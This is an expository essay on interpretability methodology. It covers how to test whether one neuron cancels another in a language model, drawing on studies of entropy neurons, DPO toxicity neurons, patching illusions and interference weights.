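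Some results are less sensitive to the choice of replacement value. When Oskin removed the circuit behind a prediction, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven percentage points of one another. But keeping only the circuit and replacing everything else preserved 33% of predictions with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Gong and colleagues found that their ranking of backup heads changed little between four replacement rules, although rankings from removing one head at a time scored between 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. They drew each random replacement once and used it in both the intact and the altered model, so that differences between draws wouldn't be mistaken for compensation. The four-run test needs the same precaution.

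A sensible main test for a suspected canceller is to set the target to its midpoint on paired prompts and also try a few doses between +1 and −1. If there are no natural pairs, the researcher can move the target in steps from its ordinary activation to its mean on similar texts and record the canceller's activation at each step. Repeating the last step with zero instead of the mean shows whether the apparent cancellation depends on the replacement value.

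## What the tests support about a neuron's function

Suppose the four-run test comes out as a researcher hoped. Deleting the target neuron alone barely changes the answer, but deleting it after the canceller has gone lowers the answer's logit a great deal. It is tempting to conclude that the target's function is to support the answer and that the canceller's function is to hold it back. The experiment supports only part of this, because talk of a neuron's function mixes five claims that need different evidence:

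| Claim | Evidence it needs | An inference that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Firing: the target is active on certain inputs | Activations on texts that fit the description and on texts that don't | From the strongest activations to all of them |
| Writing: the target adds a certain direction to the stream | The write vector and the activation's sign in the same contexts | From the write vector alone to what the neuron adds |
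| Effect: what the target writes changes the output | Interventions on the target, with later components recomputing | From the size of the direct effect to the size of the total effect |
| Offset: another neuron offsets that change | Both contributions in an ordinary run, and interventions on both neurons | From a weak ablation result to a hidden canceller |
| Purpose: offsetting is what the other neuron is for | What the model loses without the offset, and what else the neuron does | From the existence of the offset to a reason for it |

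If the target's effect grows as predicted when the canceller is removed, this supports the effect and offset claims in the contexts tested, but it leaves the purpose claim open. For example, a canceller that lowers the logits of all years once the text has mentioned one would offset a target that promotes years. Its purpose might instead be to stop the model from repeating itself, and it would oppose any other source of year predictions just as much.

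### Neurons that match a description

Even descriptions of when a neuron fires are often wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored very well. These neurons fired on only 64% of the strings that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired. One neuron that was described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

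The descriptions had scored well because the scoring used five passages with each neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. If a neuron fires on "2000" but never on "2001", the description "the years 2000 and 2001" will usually get a perfect score, because random passages rarely contain "2001".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour. For example, they ran a prompt about the year after 2023 with some neurons set to their values from a prompt about the year 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. Neurons chosen by their descriptions usually did no better than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, but it took hundreds of them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

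Cancellation could explain some of these failures, but so could wrong descriptions or many neurons having the same function. The test also counted only changes in the model's answer, so a neuron could have moved a logit modestly and still failed. The result is therefore weak evidence that any particular neuron has a canceller.

### Entropy neurons and small direct effects

A neuron can have a small direct effect without being idle or cancelled by something else. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's predictions, which is how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. One example is neuron 945 in GPT-2 Medium, which changes the size of the final stream.

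Stolfo and colleagues identified six such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small. All six have long write vectors that barely affect the differences between logits. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, first letting the final normalisation respond and then holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, the loss changed much less with the normalisation fixed, in some cases by only a small fraction of the total change.

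Entropy neurons can make the model less confident without changing the ranking of tokens because they write almost entirely into dimensions to which the unembedding gives almost no weight. About a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions are of this kind. The neurons' output lengthens the stream without favouring any token, so the normalisation divides every logit by a larger number. If the top two logits are 15 and 12 and the stream becomes 5% longer, they fall to about 14.3 and 11.4, and the first token goes from 20 times as likely as the second to 17 times.

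A cancelled neuron usually has a large direct effect on a logit, with a large opposing effect elsewhere in the model. This is because a later neuron can offset the target's whole effect on the logit while leaving its direct effect almost unchanged. Another neuron can change the target's direct effect only through the final normalisation or, if it comes earlier, by changing the target's activation. A small direct effect means that the target's output contributes little directly to the logits. The target might still act through later components or the normalisation, which only its total effect can show. If the total effect is also small, a downstream canceller is one possible explanation.

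A later experiment supports this account of entropy neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the changing divisor in each normalisation step with a constant. They report that the entropy neurons are inactive in the resulting models, as expected if they act through normalisation. The models' loss on a filtered version of the Pile was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model. GPT-2 can therefore perform nearly as well without the entropy neurons' contribution, although other components may have taken over some of their function during fine-tuning.

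Holding the stream's size s fixed also affects estimates for components other than entropy neurons. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues compared the usual fixed-s estimate with the exact change in the logit when they subtracted a head's output from the final stream. The average error was about half the average size of the exact effect. Anyone predicting an effect from fixed-s estimates alone should allow for similar errors.

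### Blaming a canceller for a missing effect

If deleting a neuron thought to promote years does not change the logits of years, another neuron may have been cancelling its effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, the name-copying heads appear about seven times as important after the negative heads are removed. But this explanation could be used to defend almost any proposed function, because the model has 36,863 other neurons that could be responsible. If 1% of them made the target neuron seem more important by chance when removed, about 370 would appear to cancel it.

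The suggestion becomes testable if it meets four conditions:

- **The researcher names the cancellers in advance.** The names should come from contributions in ordinary runs, on texts that the final test doesn't use. Choosing neurons because their removal reveals an effect assumes the conclusion.
- **The effect has a predicted sign and size.** In the earlier example of a downstream canceller, deleting the target costs 0.5 logits with the canceller present and should cost 2.0 without it. A cost of 0.6 without the canceller would count against the explanation, and so would a cost of 5.0.
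- **The effect vanishes without the target.** Removing this canceller should raise the logit by 1.5 when the target is present and change nothing when it isn't.
- **Matched neurons don't produce the same effect.** The controls for specificity described earlier apply here too.

A canceller in the target's own layer would fail the requirement that the effect vanish, but that doesn't make the requirement too strict, because such a canceller can't support the proposal. Deleting the target still reveals its full effect, as in the four-run example, unless later components change in response to the deletion and compensate for it.

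If the predictions fail, another proposed canceller is a new hypothesis that needs to be tested on new texts. After enough failures, it is more reasonable to conclude that the neuron doesn't promote years in these contexts.

A successful test would show only that the target's write can raise the logit by 2.0 when nothing offsets it. Deleting the target from the intact model still lowers the logit by only 0.5. "This neuron strongly promotes years" would therefore describe what the neuron writes fairly, but overstate how much the model's predictions depend on it.

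### Toxic neurons and preference training

A case from 2024 shows that a weak result can have a more ordinary explanation than a hidden canceller. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and can make the model less likely to produce toxic text. An earlier study had proposed that DPO does this by reducing the activity of a few "toxic neurons", which promote words such as insults.

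*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a 2024 workshop abstract, found this explanation incomplete. It measured how much each neuron wrote along a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text. Switched-off toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8% of the reduction along that direction. Other neurons added signals that pointed away from toxicity, and many neurons wrote more in the toxic direction than before.

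The 31.8% figure concerns what the neurons write, so it supports a claim about what they write. In a revised version of the work, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues measured the effect on the model's text. They took four models that had not had DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity scores in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

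Yang and colleagues then looked at every neuron that added less toxicity or opposed toxicity more after DPO. These neurons made up 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. The researchers sorted them into four groups by the direction of the write vector and the sign of the original activation, which together determine whether a neuron was adding toxicity or opposing it.

Two of the groups had been adding toxicity and added less of it after DPO, while the other two had been opposing toxicity and opposed it more. The table gives toxicity scores, where lower is better:

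| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Groups that had added toxicity changed | All four groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.337 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.307 | 0.138 |

In GPT-2 Medium, changing only the neurons that had been adding toxicity reproduced almost all of DPO's effect. Most of these neurons have negative activations and write vectors that point away from toxicity, so someone searching by write vector would have labelled them "anti-toxic". In Llama, the same kinds of neurons account for little of the drop in toxicity, and most of the drop came after Yang and colleagues also strengthened the opposing groups. But they changed the groups in a fixed order, so each group's share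 of the drop could depend on that order.

In two of the models, changing all four groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did. This is probably because, as Yang and colleagues say, the groups leave out the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO. When the researchers changed only those neurons, toxicity rose. This is good evidence that DPO's changes partly offset one another. It also suggests that the toxic neurons had so little effect because most of the change happened in other neurons, not because something hid their contribution.

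Taking part in reducing toxicity is poor evidence of what a neuron is for, because so many neurons can do it. Yang and colleagues matched or beat DPO's toxicity scores in all four models by shifting the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Other ways of choosing the neurons worked about as well. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise found that DPO makes small changes spread over many tokens and layers.

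### Effects that exist only under intervention

Removing a canceller leaves the target's full output in the stream. If the two neurons always fire together on real text, later layers never receive that output without the offset. A later neuron that is normally silent could react to the full output and produce the effect the researcher predicted. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention.

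#### The dispute over dormant pathways

This concern became prominent through a dispute over patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only an activation vector's component along one direction. In a toy network that shows the problem, three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x and depends on the input only through the third unit.

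We can also patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs and the second by 0, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the right answer by activating the second unit, which is zero on every real input, and leaves the unit that carries the signal unchanged.

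Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. Patching this direction reduced the margin for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They object, among other things, that the test for illusions also flags the direction that everyone agrees is right. The test removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output and checks whether patching the rest still works. For the third unit of the toy network, patching the rest produces only 20% of the effect, so the output would be 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the patches in MLP layers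 produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time. They would treat any such pathways found in real models as discoveries about the network's structure.

Both sides have a point, because they are interested in different claims. The patch in the toy network shows what the network can do, but not how it computes x on real inputs. A claim about a neuron's function is normally about real inputs, so an effect that depends on a dormant pathway can't support it.

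Wu and colleagues also mention the computation x − x + x. Suppose three neurons write x, −x and x to the same output. Deleting the negative neuron together with either positive neuron leaves the output at x, so there is no fact about which positive neuron the negative one cancels unless the two positive neurons behave differently on some other input.

#### How often this happens

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions relied on those pathways. To detect this reliance, they repeated each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron's activation within its range on natural prompts with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer largely disappeared, the intervention had depended on activations outside that range.

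In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on unusual activity in this way, in any model and task. This is only partly reassuring, because the check misses most cases where each neuron's activity is normal but the combination is not. When planted pathways pushed neurons out of their normal ranges, the check caught 80% to 94% of the successes that used those pathways. It caught at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

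The danger is much greater when an algorithm searches for an intervention that works. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of a trained search's successes went through planted pathways of the detectable kind when these were present. This is another reason to identify cancellers before testing what their removal does. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream rather than deleting neurons, so their rates may not apply to deletion, but the same check is easy to add to the four-run test.

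#### Opposition created by the choice of parts

A learned direction can also make cancellation appear where no separate component opposes anything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why patching part of a layer's state often changes the output more than patching all of it. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

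Suppose a state has two coordinates, switching inputs changes it by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the coordinates. Patching the whole state then changes the output by 1. The single direction with the largest effect lies at 22.5 degrees to the first coordinate. Patching along it moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and changes the output by 1.207. The remaining direction contributes −0.207. This contribution is negative only because it undoes the movement of 0.354 along the second coordinate, which came from the patch and not from switching inputs. The direction can therefore look like a canceller when it isn't one.

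Swapping individual neurons between inputs doesn't create this problem, because each neuron's activation changes only as much as the inputs make it change. If swapping the target neuron alone moves the answer by 2.0, swapping its whole layer moves it by 0.5, and the effects add, then the other neurons in the layer together push the answer back by 1.5. But a trained direction outperforming its layer shouldn't count as evidence for cancelling neurons.

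### What the offset might be for

If a canceller passes all these tests, at least three explanations could account for why training produced the offset. They predict different things about where and when removing the offset does damage.

**Calibration.** The canceller could keep the model from being too confident in what the target promotes. If so, removing it should improve predictions when the target's answer is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern for neurons that lower confidence. They also found that entropy neurons make the model less certain when it is continuing repeated text, which limits the loss if the repetition breaks off. They also argue that because training penalises large weights, neurons with such long write vectors must be useful enough to outweigh the penalty. That is a good reason to think the neurons matter, but they could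 matter for reasons other than calibration.

The purpose of entropy neurons is less settled than their mechanism. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) suggests that they may regulate copying from the context, since the attention heads that continue repeated text affect them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because neurons with the same weights could still be more active in one version than in the other.

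**Removal of used information.** The canceller could instead clear the target's output from the stream after another component has used it. If so, the canceller should come after that component. Removing the canceller should do little harm to that component's work and more to later components that need the same directions for something else. A rise in the answer's logit can't establish this, because calibration would also explain it. The better test is to restore the target's output only for components after the canceller and see which of them work less well.

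**Cleaning up interference.** The target's output could also be a mistake on some inputs. A model has far more connections to represent than its residual stream has dimensions, so training may leave some connections that are useless or harmful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example in a one-layer transformer. In "ACETYLCHOLINE", the final "E" follows the token "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh this connection, so the mistake has little effect.

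The study measures a connection's helpfulness by the average change in loss when it is removed. For a connection that adds c to the logit of a wrong token with probability p, the change is

change in loss = log(1 − p × (1 − e⁻ᶜ))

With c = 2 and p = 0.001, removing the connection lowers the loss by about 0.0009. If nothing opposed the wrong token and its probability were 0.1, removing the connection would lower the loss by about 0.09, a hundred times as much. A harmful connection therefore adds little to the loss when other paths oppose it, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

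If a canceller cleans up interference, removing it alone should therefore increase the loss on the affected inputs. Removing the target alone should leave the loss the same or slightly lower, and removing both should not increase it. If the target's output were useful, removing the target would usually increase the loss.

Even this pattern wouldn't show that cleaning up is the canceller's main function. A component that promotes upper-case endings after "IN" lowers the relative score of "utions" as a side effect, and the model would need such a component anyway. The same transformer also contains cancellation with no obvious benefit. One of its features receives information about position by two routes, one direct and one through attention. The two inputs almost cancel, with a slope of −0.993, so their sum is roughly constant. Someone who looked only at the direct connections would wrongly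 conclude that position determines when this feature is active.

The study also shows how much data it can take to support a claim about purpose. A single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the researchers averaged over a billion tokens to estimate how helpful each sampled connection is. In one sample of 7,765 connections, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. This ratio may understate the problem of interference, because the measurement leaves in place whatever opposes each connection, and interference that the model successfully cancels would look nearly harmless. The model is also tiny, and its connections run between tokens, positions and learned features, not between neurons.

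To help choose between these accounts, a researcher could delete the canceller and continue training the model. If another neuron starts to offset the target in the same contexts, the offset is probably useful in itself. If the target's harmful output shrinks instead, the canceller was more likely compensating for a mistake.
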